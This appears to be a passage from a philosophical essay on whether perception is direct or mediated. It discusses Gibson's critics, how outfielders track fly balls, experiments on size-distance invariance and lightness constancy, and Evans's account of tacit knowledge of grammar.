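The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different problem in *How direct is visual perception?* (1981). They argued that it is empty to say people perceive things by "directly picking up" invariants unless something limits what can count as an invariant. Without a limit, we could say that people recognize shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe, since all shoes and only shoes have it. We could also say that the art historian Bernard Berenson, who could tell a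 genuine Leonardo at a glance, picked up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. Neither answer would explain how the recognition happens.

Fodor and Pylyshyn look for a suitable limit in Gibson's writings and reject four. Gibson says that animals perceive "ecological" properties, such as being cluttered or edible, but his only test for whether a property is ecological is whether animals like us can perceive it. A second limit would allow only properties that laws connect with the light. This excludes being a painting by Leonardo, but it also excludes being edible, since edible things have no common effect on light. Gibson cared a good deal about such *affordances*, his term for what an object allows an animal to do. A limit to the properties people readily notice would leave out texture gradients, which took careful experiments to discover. Finally, Gibson says that whole perceptual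 systems, including the eyes, head and body, pick things up, but he gives no rule for what belongs to a system. If the brain belongs, the system can pick up whatever people can see.

Their own proposal is that vision picks up only certain properties of light and infers everything about objects from those. They grant that some direct pickup is unavoidable on any theory, because inference has to start somewhere.

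The charge of emptiness works well against shoes and paintings but not against the horizon ratio. We can define the ratio on a sheet of glass without mentioning perception, geometry connects it with height on flat ground, and we know where relying on it should cause errors. Fodor and Pylyshyn would reply that the ratio is a property of the light, so the observer must still infer the height. If they are right, perceiving size involves inference from the ratio and perhaps the observer's eye height. That inference can still be direct with respect to distance, because distance is not one of its premises.

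Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied the same year, concentrating on laws. They noted that Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that direct perception of affordances would be possible if laws connected affordances with patterns in the light. The disagreement is over whether there are such laws. Turvey and Carello (1985) look for them at the "ecological scale", meaning laws that hold for a certain kind of animal in its usual surroundings. The optical flow that a moving car generates follows from laws, but the car's connection with its licence does not.

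This seems a reasonable defence for size, motion and some affordances. Whether an animal can walk under a branch depends on the ratio of the branch's height to its own, which the light can specify. The defence is much harder to make for edibility, because a ripe berry and a poisonous one may reflect light in nearly the same way. A law that held only where no poisonous berries grow would be more a fact about the local environment than about light.

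Fodor and Pylyshyn also raise the problem of error. If directly perceiving that something is edible implies that it is edible, then a person who mistakes a toadstool for food is not perceiving directly, and Gibson needs a separate account of what that person is doing. They find it inconceivable that perception and misperception have different kinds of mechanism. They report that Turvey and Shaw suggested in 1979 that perception is not the kind of thing that can be right or wrong, a suggestion they consider desperate.

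A Gibsonian has a better answer for the object on the bank. The observer correctly detects the ratio as 2, by the same mechanism as on flat ground, but the judgement is mistaken because the ratio doesn't specify height when the object stands on a bank. But this answer commits the Gibsonian to saying that the judgement of 3.2 m has a content that can be false, which is a reason to say that the observer represents the object's height. The observer need not also represent its distance, since the mistake can be explained without any error about distance.

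### Running to catch a fly ball

Catching a ball is closer to what Gibson wanted to explain than judging the height of a tree is. When a batter hits a baseball high, an outfielder has a few seconds to reach the place where it will land. One explanation, which *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* traces to Saxberg, is that the fielder perceives the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, uses them in an internal simulation of its flight to predict where it will land, then runs there and waits. On this account, the landing point is an intermediate quantity between what the fielder sees and where the fielder runs.

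In 1968 Seville Chapman described a way of doing without it. Suppose that the ball starts at eye height, meets no air resistance and flies straight towards a fielder who is already standing at the landing point. Let v be its horizontal speed, T its total flight time and g the acceleration due to gravity. Since the ball is back at eye height at time T, its initial upward speed must be gT/2, and its height above the eye at time t is

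(gT/2)t − gt²/2 = (gt/2)(T − t).

Its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). The tangent of the elevation angle, the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, is the height divided by the distance:

tan α = (gt/2)(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v).

The time remaining cancels, much as distance cancels in the horizon ratio, so the tangent rises at a constant rate of g/(2v). At 20 m/s, this is 9.81/40, or 0.245 per second. If the fielder is standing in the wrong place, the tangent does not rise at a constant rate. The table gives the tangent for a ball that has a horizontal speed of 20 m/s and lands after 4 seconds, 80 m from the batter.

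| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 10 m too near the batter | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| 10 m too far back | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The ball will go over the fielder's head if the tangent rises faster and faster, and will drop in front of them if its rise slows down.

The rule also works for a running fielder. A fielder who starts 20 m behind the landing point and runs in at a steady 5 m/s will arrive after 4 seconds. The gap between ball and fielder closes at 25 m/s, and the tangent rises at a constant 9.81/50, or 0.196 per second. This rate differs from that for a stationary fielder, but the rule only requires it to be constant. Fielders can therefore reach the ball by adjusting their speed to keep the tangent rising at a constant rate. This strategy, called *optical acceleration cancellation*, requires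 no values for gravity or for the ball's speed, distance or landing point.

The fielder, like the planimeter, would still have to register something. Höfer, Raisch and colleagues (2018) proved in *No free lunch in ball catching* that Chapman's strategy needs only the speed at which the tangent changes, not its acceleration. That makes the strategy more plausible for a real eye, because acceleration is harder to measure.

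### The virtual-reality test

Fielders run in a way that keeps the tangent rising steadily. But all the main theories predict successful catches and similar running paths, so this does little to show which one is correct. According to one of them, the linear optical trajectory theory, fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line.

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) tested the theories against each other in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*. Twelve experienced ball players wore headsets that displayed a virtual ball, and they could run freely. On some trials, the researchers changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, which sent it along a path that no real ball could follow. The players moved forwards or backwards as they would to cancel the new optical acceleration. Their movements did not fit the linear trajectory theory or the prediction theory. The researchers concluded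 that vision guides the fielder continuously "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory". Brown University (2010) reports Warren's view that this counts against theories on which people carry a model of physical laws in their heads.

The experiment is good evidence that fielders don't simply predict the landing point from the start of the flight and then stop paying attention. But a fielder who made a new prediction several times a second would also react to a change in mid-flight, so the experiment doesn't rule out internal models in general.

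Optical acceleration also doesn't explain some things fielders can do, such as telling that a ball is out of reach. The tangent is the same for a ball 1 m up and 1 m away as for one 10 m up and 10 m away, so a given optical acceleration might require a small change of speed or an impossible one. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, reasoned that people who relied on optical acceleration could recognise an uncatchable ball only once they were running at full speed and still couldn't cancel the acceleration.

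Researchers had a machine fire tennis balls towards six people with long experience of ball sports, who tried to catch as many as they could and called "no" when a ball seemed out of reach. In the 218 trials analysed, the participants were running on average at 46% of their top speed when they called, and some were standing still. They had exceeded 90% of top speed before calling in fewer than 1% of these trials. Yet nobody called "no" and then caught the ball.

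So these people had information about the flight beyond its optical acceleration, but they need not have represented the landing point. Postma and colleagues suspect there is another optical variable, not yet identified, that relates the flight to the fielder's running ability. The experimenters also assumed the participants' calls were accurate, without checking them against what each person could have reached. The safest conclusion is that guiding a run and judging whether to attempt the catch may rely on different variables, even when the same person does both within two seconds.

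### From running paths to mechanisms

Simulations make it harder still to infer a mechanism from a running path. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, built a simulated catcher that uses everything Chapman's strategy avoids. It keeps an estimate of the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, and a measure of its uncertainty. At each moment it predicts the rest of the flight, plans the movements that best trade off missing the ball against effort and uncertainty, makes the first movement and then replans.

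When the ball flew 15 m in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 m from where it would land, the catcher ran much as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose steadily, and the catcher's path also satisfied the other rules of thumb in the literature, including the straight-line rule. Someone who saw only the path might conclude that the catcher was cancelling optical acceleration, although the program contains no instruction to do so.

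The two kinds of catcher behave differently when the ball is too far away to reach while running backwards. The simulated catcher then turns away from the ball, sprints, and looks round again near the end. Chapman's strategy can't produce this, because a fielder who isn't looking at the ball has no optical acceleration to cancel. The best outfielders are said to do the same, and when they do, they must rely on some internal estimate while they can't see the ball. It is less clear that they use such an estimate on an ordinary catch.

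Höfer and colleagues gave a learning program camera input and let it search for a good way to turn that input directly into movements, in a simplified world with only forward and backward motion. It found a policy equivalent to Chapman's without being programmed with it. In a separate comparison of the two approaches, catchers that predicted the ball's flight coped better with random noise but failed if their model left out air resistance. Catchers that used viewing angles coped well with air resistance but badly with noise. Researchers could look for these characteristic failures in people.

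Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) did something of this kind in *The predictive outfielder* by changing gravity. Under any constant gravity, the tangent rises steadily for a fielder in the right place. Their alternative model continuously updates its predictions of when and where the ball will land, using optical variables together with values for gravity and the ball's size. Under ordinary gravity it predicts almost the same paths as acceleration cancellation, so Fink's results could not have distinguished the two.

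The researchers tested twelve people in virtual reality and analysed data from eleven. The ball started 40 m away and landed 3 m from the participant's starting position. Gravity was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. When it was stronger, paths curved more for people running forwards and less for people running backwards. The cancellation model did not predict this pattern, even with more adjustable parameters. The predictive model did, on the assumption that people use a mixture of about 19% Earth's gravity and 81% simulated gravity. Someone who partly expects normal gravity will overestimate how long a ball takes to fall under stronger gravity.

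This is the best evidence so far that fielders predict, though it comes from few people and small changes in gravity. It does not settle whether fielders represent gravity itself. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that fielders need not, because a combination of optical variables could indicate how strong the simulated gravity is.

A fielder may not need to represent even the landing point. In the model, the fielder's running is controlled by the required speed, which is the distance to the landing point divided by the time left. For sideways running, this quotient simplifies to the ball's size times the rate at which its direction changes, divided by its visual angle. The simplified expression includes neither the landing point nor the time left, so a fielder could run sideways at the right speed without a state that represents either. It also doesn't include gravity, but gravity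 did affect the participants' sideways movement, contrary to the model.

The participants also had to estimate time. The ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and they pressed a button when they thought it was back at eye height. They pressed too late under strong gravity, as they would if they relied partly on gravity's normal value. Detecting the required running speed would not help with this task, because the same speed is right for covering 3 m in 1 second and 6 m in 2 seconds.

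## Experiments on whether perceived size and lightness depend on perceived distance and light

Researchers studying size perception look for errors that reveal the use of a wrong value, as the late button presses did. If people use distance to judge size, anyone who misjudges the distance should also misjudge the size, by the amount the size formula predicts.

### Size-distance invariance and Emmert's law

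According to the *size-distance invariance hypothesis*, perceived size equals visual angle multiplied by perceived distance, up to a constant. With a prime for each perceived quantity,

S′ = k × A × D′,

where k is 1 if perception follows the geometry exactly. Suppose that a post 1 m tall stands 10 m away, so that its visual angle is 0.1 radian. Someone who sees it at 8 m should see it as 0.8 m tall, and someone who sees it at 12 m should see it as 1.2 m tall. A 20% error in distance becomes a 20% error in size.

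The equation relates perceived size to perceived distance without implying that either produces the other. If people got size and distance separately from the same cues, as Berkeley thought, their judgements could still satisfy the equation whenever the cues were good. Only the causal version, on which the visual system derives size from the visual angle and perceived distance, is a mediated explanation. Kim (2018), in *Independence of Size and Distance in Binocular Vision*, calls it by its usual name, the "taking-into-account" model.

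The classic support for the hypothesis is Emmert's law, which dates from 1881. Someone who stares at a bright shape and then looks at a wall sees an afterimage that looks larger the farther away the wall is. According to the law, the afterimage's perceived size is proportional to the wall's distance, so one that spans 4.28 degrees should look about 15 cm across at 2 m and 45 cm across at 6 m. The affected patch of retina stays the same, so something else must change the perceived size, and distance is the obvious candidate.

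But the view of the wall changes too. If the wall has 10 cm tiles, the afterimage covers one and a half of them at 2 m and four and a half at 6 m. A system that compared the afterimage with the tiles would obey Emmert's law without any state that represents distance.

Millard, Sperandio and Chouinard (2025), in *The size-distance scaling of real objects and afterimages*, tested the law with and without visible surroundings. Twenty people looked at a black screen placed at ten distances between about 2 and 6 m. On each trial they saw either the afterimage of a ring or a real ring scaled to the same visual angle. They estimated its distance aloud, then adjusted a ring on the screen to match what they had seen. The researchers scored how far each person's judgements departed from the predicted rise with distance, where 0% is perfect agreement and 100% a complete breakdown. The last column of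 the table gives the correlation between people's departures in size and in distance.

| Viewing | Stimulus | Departure in size | Departure in distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both eyes, lamp on | Real ring | 17% | 12% | 0.25 |
| | Afterimage | 17% | 14% | 0.55 |
| One eye, lamp on | Real ring | 21% | 16% | 0.73 |
| | Afterimage | 32% | 25% | 0.54 |
| Darkness | Real ring | 40% | 38% | 0.70 |
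| | Afterimage | 82% | 96% | −0.08 |

Judgements of size and distance both got worse as the researchers removed cues. In four of the six conditions, the people who were worse at judging distance were also significantly worse at judging size. A mediated explanation predicts this, but we'd also expect it if some people make poorer use of the cues that inform both judgements.

The correlation vanished for afterimages in the dark, and Millard and colleagues infer that the two errors arise independently there. This inference seems too strong, because nearly everyone did very badly on both measures in that condition, which left little variation to correlate.

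Another difficulty is that people made their match on the same screen. Anyone who reproduced the visual angle they remembered would have scored perfectly without using distance, even though the adjustable ring started at a random size. This strategy would have worked equally well for afterimages in the dark, and participants can't have relied on it there, but they may have used it with the lamp on.

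### Comparing a width with a distance

The hypothesis also predicts that, whether or not people see distance correctly, the ratio of perceived size to perceived distance (S′/D′) depends only on the visual angle.

Foley (1972), in *The size-distance relation and intrinsic geometry of visual space*, tested how perceived size relates to perceived distance in two experiments where people had only the primary cues to distance, such as vergence. People matched a width facing them to their distance from it. When the two looked equal, the width was only about half the distance, so a 50 cm width seen from 1 m away looked equal to its distance.

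A width of 50 cm at 1 m spans 28 degrees. A width equal to its distance would span 53 degrees. If people calculate size from visual angle and distance, they should therefore overestimate the angle by nearly a factor of two. They overestimated it by much less. Foley took this as evidence against the hypothesis and suggested that people process size and distance in two independent ways.

A defender can set k to about 2. The hypothesis then still predicts that errors in perceived distance produce proportional errors in perceived size, but geometry no longer explains why a width should look twice as long as calculated. The defender could also suppose that the visual system uses a different angle from the one people report. Foley's result is hard to reconcile with the simple hypothesis, in which all three quantities are perceived and k is 1, but it does not rule out these looser versions.

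### The size-distance paradox

If the visual angle stays the same, whatever looks larger should also look farther away, but people often report that it looks nearer. According to Kim, Gruber found in 1954 that people who consistently underestimated an object's relative size consistently overestimated its relative distance, and many later experiments have replicated the finding. Psychologists call this the *size-distance paradox*.

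In the moon illusion, the best-known case, the moon looks much larger on the horizon than overhead. Yet it spans about half a degree wherever it is in the sky, and its image is even slightly smaller on the horizon, because the viewer is then farther from it by about the radius of the Earth. A traditional explanation, based on the size formula, is that the ground stretching out below the horizon moon makes it seem more distant. But most people say that the moon looks nearer on the horizon.

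Supporters of the traditional explanation, including Irvin Rock, replied by distinguishing the distance the visual system registers from the distance viewers report. In their view, the visual system registers the moon on the horizon as far away, and this makes it look large. Viewers then infer from its apparent size that it must be close. They report this inferred distance, which plays no part in making the moon look large.

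Walter Gogel and José Da Silva developed a similar idea into a *two-process theory* in the 1980s. A perceptual process obeys the size-distance invariance hypothesis, and a cognitive process operates when an object looks "off-sized", meaning larger or smaller than the viewer thinks it should be. Suppose someone in a dark room sees a 9 cm tall playing card that spans 0.03 radian, and the visual system places it 1.5 m away. The card then looks 4.5 cm tall. The viewer knows how big playing cards are, decides that this one must be farther away than it looks, and reports a distance of 3 m.

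In *An analysis of perceptions from changes in optical size*, Gogel (1998) measured how much of people's experience the perceptual process could explain. In the first experiment, twelve graduate students sat in the dark and looked with one eye at outline squares on a screen 40 cm away. The squares ranged from 6.6 to 22.2 cm wide, and when they appeared in order of size, they looked like a single square approaching or receding. The students reported its apparent width by pulling two unseen posts apart, and its apparent movement by sliding the posts away from themselves.

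Gogel used the reported widths in the formula to calculate how far the square should have seemed to move. If its width seems to grow in exact proportion to its image, for example, it should seem to stay where it is. But Swanston and Gogel had found considerable apparent movement in an earlier experiment even when the formula predicted none. In the 1998 experiments, the formula accounted for more of the perceived depth when squares of different sizes were shown together than when they were shown one after another. Gogel attributed the rest to the cognitive process.

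This may be right, but Gogel inferred the cognitive process from the discrepancy it was meant to explain. A second task can provide a more independent check. In *The size-distance paradox is a cognitive phenomenon*, Mon-Williams and Tresilian (1999) reasoned that if thoughts about size affect only conscious judgements of distance, the paradox should disappear when people act on the distance instead of describing it. The paradox appeared when people estimated a target's distance aloud, but not when a separate group pointed at the target.

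This is good evidence that the distances people say can differ from the distance that guides the hand. It also weakens the paradox as an argument against mediated explanations, since the distance that guides the hand might be the one that determines perceived size. The results from Gogel's students are harder to explain this way, because they used their hands and their settings still departed from the formula. But they were setting posts to match an impression, which is more like giving an estimate than reaching for a target.

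### Judging size and distance separately

Kim asked whether size and distance vary together when people report both with a hand they cannot see. Eighteen students wearing stereoscopic glasses saw a virtual cube, 3 to 11 cm wide and 34 to 46 cm away. They slid a block to match its distance and then showed the cube's width between finger and thumb. When the cube was 40 cm away, they placed the block 27.5 cm away on average. A 7 cm cube at 40 cm that appears to be 27.5 cm away should look 4.8 cm wide, but their average setting for 7 cm cubes was 9.4 cm.

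Much of this error probably came from how participants used their hands. The settings were between 2.2 and 2.4 cm too wide for every size of cube, as they would be if people misjudged the gap between finger and thumb by a constant amount. In another experiment, fifteen new participants first had nine practice trials in which the experimenter corrected their hands. Their settings were then on average only 0.2 cm too wide and 1.3 cm too near.

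Trial-to-trial variation is more informative. A mediated explanation predicts that if someone happens to see a cube as nearer than usual, it will also look smaller. So even with the cube's true size, distance and angles held constant, judged size and judged distance should be positively correlated. The correlation was 0.06 in the first experiment and 0.09 in the second.

Noise from unsteady hands would weaken the correlation, but it would have to be large to explain a value as low as 0.09. Suppose the estimate of distance varies between trials with variance v, measured in proportional terms, and each response adds independent noise with variance r. The correlation between responses is then v/(v + r), which equals 0.09 only if r is about ten times v. That could happen if the internal estimate hardly changes between trials, so the result counts against mediation but does not rule it out.

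Kim also found that judged size closely followed true size when the other variables were held constant (a correlation of 0.71), and concluded that people perceive size directly. This argument is weaker because size is the product of angle and distance, and the analysis removed only the linear effects of each. A system that multiplied the two would also leave a correlation between true and judged size.

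Kim proposes that people use a binocular ratio instead of distance. For a small object straight ahead, the visual angle A is about S/D. The angle C between the two lines of sight is about b/D, where b is the distance between the eyes. Then

S = b × A/C,

and D has cancelled, as it does in the horizon ratio. (Kim's own expression combines four angles, so that it also covers objects off to one side.) If the eyes are 6 cm apart, a 7 cm object at 40 cm gives angles of 0.175 and 0.15 radian, and 6 × 0.175/0.15 = 7.

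In a third experiment, Kim changed the effective distance between the participants' eyes. They overestimated both size and distance when the separation was narrower and underestimated both when it was wider. Helmholtz had seen the same effect in 1857, when he widened this separation with mirrors and a landscape looked like "a very exquisite and exact model" of itself.

Kim counts this as support for the ratio, but a mediated explanation predicts it too. The distance to the object is b/C, so multiplying A by the distance gives the same answer as multiplying b by A/C. If the separation doubles and the visual system still uses the old value of b, both procedures make the object look half its real size. If perceived distance mediates perceived size, an error in distance should produce a matching error in size.

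Other researchers separated size from distance by changing the surroundings. People looked with one eye down an "optical tunnel" of alternating black and white rings and judged the size and distance of targets inside it. The tunnel continued behind the target, stopped at the target, or stopped there with a flat picture showing the rings that would have been visible beyond.

None of the changes to the tunnel altered the target's visual angle, so on a mediated explanation, judged size should change in proportion to judged distance. Instead, the changes affected the two judgements differently, and the correlation between them was not significant once the researchers controlled for the other variables. This is somewhat better evidence than Kim's correlations, because the researchers changed the scene as well as comparing errors, but it still concerns only the distance that people report.

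### Turning the eyes without the viewer's knowledge

To test whether perceived size depends on a distance that the viewer does not report, an experimenter can change a cue that the visual system might use, such as vergence, and see whether judged size changes too. In the Taylor illusion, a bright flash leaves an afterimage of the viewer's own hand. When the viewer moves the hand towards the face in complete darkness, the afterimage seems to shrink.

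Sperandio and colleagues (2013) moved participants' eyes and hand in opposite directions, one inwards and the other outwards. Linton (2021) recounts in *Does Vergence Affect Perceived Size?* that the afterimage changed size with the eyes and not with the hand, by almost as much as when the two moved together. One representative participant's estimates rose from about 3.3 cm with the eyes converging at 25 cm to 6.3 cm at 50 cm, close to the doubling that the formula predicts.

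Linton suspected that the participants knew too much about the changes in distance, because they could feel their hand moving or see that a light was moving in depth. In Linton's own experiment, eleven people, including Linton, looked at a dim red target in the dark while a screen showed each eye a separate image. Over 5 seconds the images moved so that the eyes had to converge at 25 cm instead of 50 cm, too gradually for the movement to reveal the distance. Meanwhile the target grew or shrank by up to 20%, and people said whether it had got bigger or smaller.

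If the visual system made full use of vergence, halving the distance would halve the perceived size. Even a target that grew by 20% would look 40% smaller, so people should have answered "smaller" on every trial. Instead, they were evenly divided between the two answers when the target's size changed by −0.2% (95% interval −1.8% to 1.4%), so the eyes' movement had no detectable effect on perceived size.

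Linton didn't track the participants' eyes, so they may not have converged fully. But nobody reported seeing double, and for a target of this size, people on average notice misalignments larger than about 2.5 degrees. With eyes 6.3 cm apart, full convergence at 25 cm requires an angle of 14.4 degrees. Eyes that fell short by 2.5 degrees would still have converged at 30 cm, and the target should have looked about 40% smaller if its image had not changed.

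The growth or shrinkage of the image may also have overwhelmed the vergence signal, since an isolated shape that grows in the dark seems to approach. Linton points out that some trials changed the target's size by only 1 or 2%, less than most people could detect. With the image almost constant, vergence should have made the target seem to shrink, but people couldn't tell which way its size was changing.

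The experiment is among the strongest evidence against a mediated explanation, because it does not rely on anyone's report of distance. However, it counts only against the use of vergence, and the visual system might still work out size from a distance based on texture, height in the image or familiar objects. *A Bayesian model of distance perception from ocular convergence* describes an active debate over whether people can judge absolute distance from vergence, and cites an early experiment by Swenson in which they did so very accurately between 25 and 40 cm.

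In Linton's explanation of the Taylor illusion, people know that the hand is coming closer, which should make its image grow, so when the image stays the same they conclude that the hand is shrinking. This explanation is also mediated, but by a belief about distance instead of a visual estimate of it.

### Lightness and the strength of the light

Illumination plays the same role in perceiving lightness as distance does in perceiving size. A surface's *luminance* L (the light it sends to the eye) is the product of illumination I and reflectance R, so a black paper in sunlight can send more light to the eye than a white paper indoors. Yet people still see the first as black and the second as white.

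A system that had an estimate I′ of the illumination could recover the reflectance by division:

R′ = L/I′.

Errors about the light should again cause errors about the surface, but in the opposite direction. If a surface sends 40 units of light to the eye under a light of 50 units, its reflectance is 0.8. Someone who takes the light to be 80 units should judge the reflectance to be 0.5 and see the surface as darker than it is.

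Rutherford and Brainard (2002), in *Lightness Constancy*, tested this illumination-estimation hypothesis with two chambers. Observers first adjusted the light in one chamber until it looked the same as the light in the other. They then adjusted a test patch in one chamber until it looked the same shade of grey as a patch in the other. These matches made perceived illumination (I′) and perceived reflectance (R′) equal in the two chambers. If observers calculate lightness from the illumination they see, the two patches should then have sent the same amount of light to the eye, but they sent different amounts.

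This prediction, like Foley's, doesn't require people to perceive anything correctly. An observer who sees both lights as 80 units when they are actually 60 and 100 should still end up with equal luminances. The result is therefore strong evidence against the version of the hypothesis that Rutherford and Brainard tested, in which the estimate is the illumination that observers consciously see.

In a second experiment, they changed the area immediately around a patch, which could alter the patch's lightness without altering the perceived illumination. This result alone is less damaging to the view that lightness depends on perceived illumination, because the visual system might first allow for the illumination and then adjust for contrast with neighbouring surfaces. Illumination would then be one of several influences on lightness.

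In *Can illumination estimates provide the basis for color constancy?*, Granzier, Brenner and Smeets (2009) report a similar test with colour. People were very poor at judging a lamp's colour from the light reflected by the scene, but much better at judging the colour of a surface in it. If people worked out surface colours from the lamp colour they report, their errors about the lamp should cause errors about surfaces too. Granzier and colleagues conclude that the visual system relies on relationships that stay the same when the illumination changes.

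The ratio between two surfaces under the same light is one such relationship. Surfaces with reflectances of 0.8 and 0.4 send 40 and 20 units of light to the eye when the illumination is 50 units, and 80 and 40 when it is 100. The ratio is 2 both times because the illumination cancels. To use this ratio, a system has to group together surfaces that are in the same light, but it doesn't need to have a state for how strong that light is. The ratio gives only relative reflectances, so the system needs another rule to decide which surface is white.

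Later experiments tested this account against lighting estimation in a three-dimensional scene. Turning a target surface should make it look darker if people estimate the lighting, but lighter if they compare equally lit surfaces. The results clearly favoured comparison. Removing the shadows and glossy highlights that are supposed to reveal the direction of the light made no difference. These experiments don't depend on what people say about the light, so they also count against the idea that viewers estimate the lighting but cannot report their estimate, provided the estimate is based on those cues.

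### Equivalent illuminants

David Brainard, who helped to refute the hypothesis about perceived illumination, has also built successful models of lightness that contain an estimate of illumination. In these *equivalent-illuminant* models, observers calculate lightness correctly but from a wrong estimate of the illumination. The equivalent illuminant is the light that would make their judgements correct.

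Bloj, Ripamonti and colleagues (2004), in *An Equivalent Illuminant Model for the Effect of Surface Slant on Perceived Lightness*, applied the idea to grey cards that faced towards or away from a lamp. The luminance of a matt card is proportional to

R × (cos(d − n) + F),

where d is the direction of the lamp, n is the direction the card faces, and F is the amount of diffuse light relative to the lamp's direct light. An observer who knew d and F could divide the luminance by the expression in brackets and see the card as the same grey at every slant. Bloj and colleagues instead searched for the values of d and F that best reproduced each observer's matches.

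The model fitted most observers, with an average error only slightly larger than the variability in their own matches. When the lamp moved from left to right, the average fitted light direction shifted by 51 degrees, compared with 55 degrees for the values that best described the real lighting. The fitted values also explained large differences between observers. Some behaved as though nearly all the light were diffuse, which amounts to ignoring the slant and judging the card by its luminance. On a scale from 0 (this behaviour) to 1 (perfect constancy), the average was 0.57.

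So observers behaved as though they had estimated where the light was, and adjusted that estimate when the light moved. But nobody asked them where it was, and the fitted values came only from their judgements of lightness. Bloj and colleagues caution against identifying these values with perceived illumination, because earlier attempts to link the two had failed. A system could produce the same matches by learning how luminance changes with slant under different lamps, without a separate state for d or F.

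In *A Bayesian model of lightness perception that incorporates spatial variation in the illumination*, Allred and Brainard (2013) went further by using an algorithm to estimate the illumination from the image. The input was a checkerboard of 25 squares, so the algorithm had to estimate 25 illuminations and 25 reflectances from only 25 luminances. It chose the most probable combination given assumptions about typical scenes, including that illumination usually changes gradually.

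Seven observers had judged the lightness of the central square in nine different checkerboards. The model reproduced the effects of making the other squares brighter or darker overall, and the way these effects depended on the squares' position, but it missed some finer features of the data. Allred and Brainard compared only the estimated reflectances with the observers' judgements, so they did not separately test the 25 illuminations.

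### When a registered quantity can be wrong

A defender of mediation can answer many of these results by saying that the visual system uses a registered distance or illumination, not the value people report. The pointing experiment gives some independent reason to think that people have more than one value for distance.

Without further restrictions, though, the reply can fit any judgement of size, because for every judged size S′ and visual angle A, a registered distance of S′/A makes the formula true. Kim's untrained participants set 9.4 cm for a 7 cm cube. For a cube 40 cm away, their registered distance would have to be about 54 cm, although they placed the cube at 27.5 cm. The size judgement alone could not show that 54 cm was wrong. Similarly, an equivalent illuminant can fit any judgement of lightness if the theorist fits it to lightness alone.

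The registered value can be tested when more than one judgement depends on it. The simplest case is two objects at the same distance, such as a post and a gate standing side by side. If the visual system registers their distance as 8 m instead of 10 m, both should look 20% too small. If the post looks 20% too small and the gate 10% too large, one registered distance cannot explain both.

Different kinds of judgement provide a harder test. In an experiment that *A Bayesian model of distance perception from ocular convergence* describes, Gogel and Tietz had people move their heads from side to side while looking at a stationary light. A viewer who misjudges the light's distance should see it move. If the head moves sideways by m, the light's direction changes by about m/D. A stationary light at the registered distance D′ would have changed direction by m/D′. The viewer should therefore see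 the light move with the head by

m × (1 − D′/D).

Suppose a light is 2 m away, the head moves 10 cm, and the light seems to move 5 cm in the same direction. The registered distance is then 1 m. If the light is a disc that spans 0.1 radian, it should look 10 cm across instead of its true 20 cm. The viewer never has to report a distance, so the test works even if the viewer has no conscious access to the registered value. If the disc looks 20 cm across but still seems to move 5 cm, the size judgement implies a distance of 2 m and the motion judgement implies 1 m, so they cannot both come from a single registered distance.

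Each judgement may have its own error. Kim's participants, for example, held their finger and thumb 2 cm too far apart. An experimenter can allow for constant errors by changing a distance cue and comparing how much each judgement changes. If the change halves the registered distance, judged size should halve, and the apparent movement and the point the hand reaches for should change by the amounts that geometry predicts.

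The same test can be applied to light. Suppose an observer's lightness matches imply that the lamp is 20 degrees to the right of its true position. If the visual system uses one shared estimate of the lamp's position, the observer should make the same mistake when judging the shape of a shaded surface or where a shadow ought to fall. If these judgements consistently imply different lamp positions, the evidence favours separate procedures.

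A theorist could posit one registered distance for size, another for movement and a third for pointing, and the brain may well contain several such values. But the theorist would then have to specify which cues determine each one, and accept it as evidence against the proposal if changing those cues leaves the judgement unchanged, as in Linton's result.

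## Tacit knowledge: matching the steps of a theory to causes in the system

Whether one registered distance or several lie behind people's judgements depends on the causal structure inside the viewer. Philosophers of language have argued over a similar question about grammar since W. V. Quine raised it. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two Danish schools that teach boys English using different systems of rules, which allow exactly the same sentences. Both systems *fit* every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Both also fit native speakers' English, but on Quine's account neither guides native speakers, because a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it.

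The linguist Noam Chomsky held that native speakers follow one particular system of rules, although they can't state it. Quine asked what evidence could show which system that is. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. If both grammars allow the same strings, speakers' opinions about which strings sound right can't show which grammar they follow. Asking speakers about the parts doesn't help either, since linguists don't yet know what would make one answer correct. Quine thought the evidence would have to come from something else that speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some transformations of a sentence and rejecting others.

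The same challenge arises for explanations of perceived size, because a mediated explanation and a direct one can both fit every judgement a viewer makes.

### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine's challenge in 1981 with the example of a tiny language. Wright (1986) sets out and criticises the example in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If a is a name for John and F means "is bald", then Fa means that John is bald.

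One theory of this language, T1, lists the meaning of each sentence separately, using 100 axioms. Another, T2, has only 21. Ten specify who each name refers to, and ten specify the condition a person must meet for each predicate to apply. The last is a rule for combining a name with a predicate: the sentence is true if the predicate applies to the person named. The two theories assign the same meanings to all 100 sentences.

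Evans proposed that a speaker who tacitly knows T2 has 20 internal states, one for each word. Two of these states help cause the speaker's understanding of any sentence, and each state contributes to understanding ten sentences. A speaker who tacitly knows T1 has 100 separate states instead.

The difference shows when a speaker learns or forgets a word. Suppose someone knows all the predicates and nine of the ten names, and learns the tenth name from a single sentence. With a state for each word, they should immediately understand the other nine sentences containing that name, but with a state for each sentence, they would still have to learn those nine. Similarly, a speaker with a state for each word who forgets the name a should lose all ten sentences containing it and keep the other 90, whereas a speaker with 100 separate states could lose Fa and keep Ga. This is observable evidence of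 the kind Quine wanted, and it goes beyond speakers' opinions about sentences.

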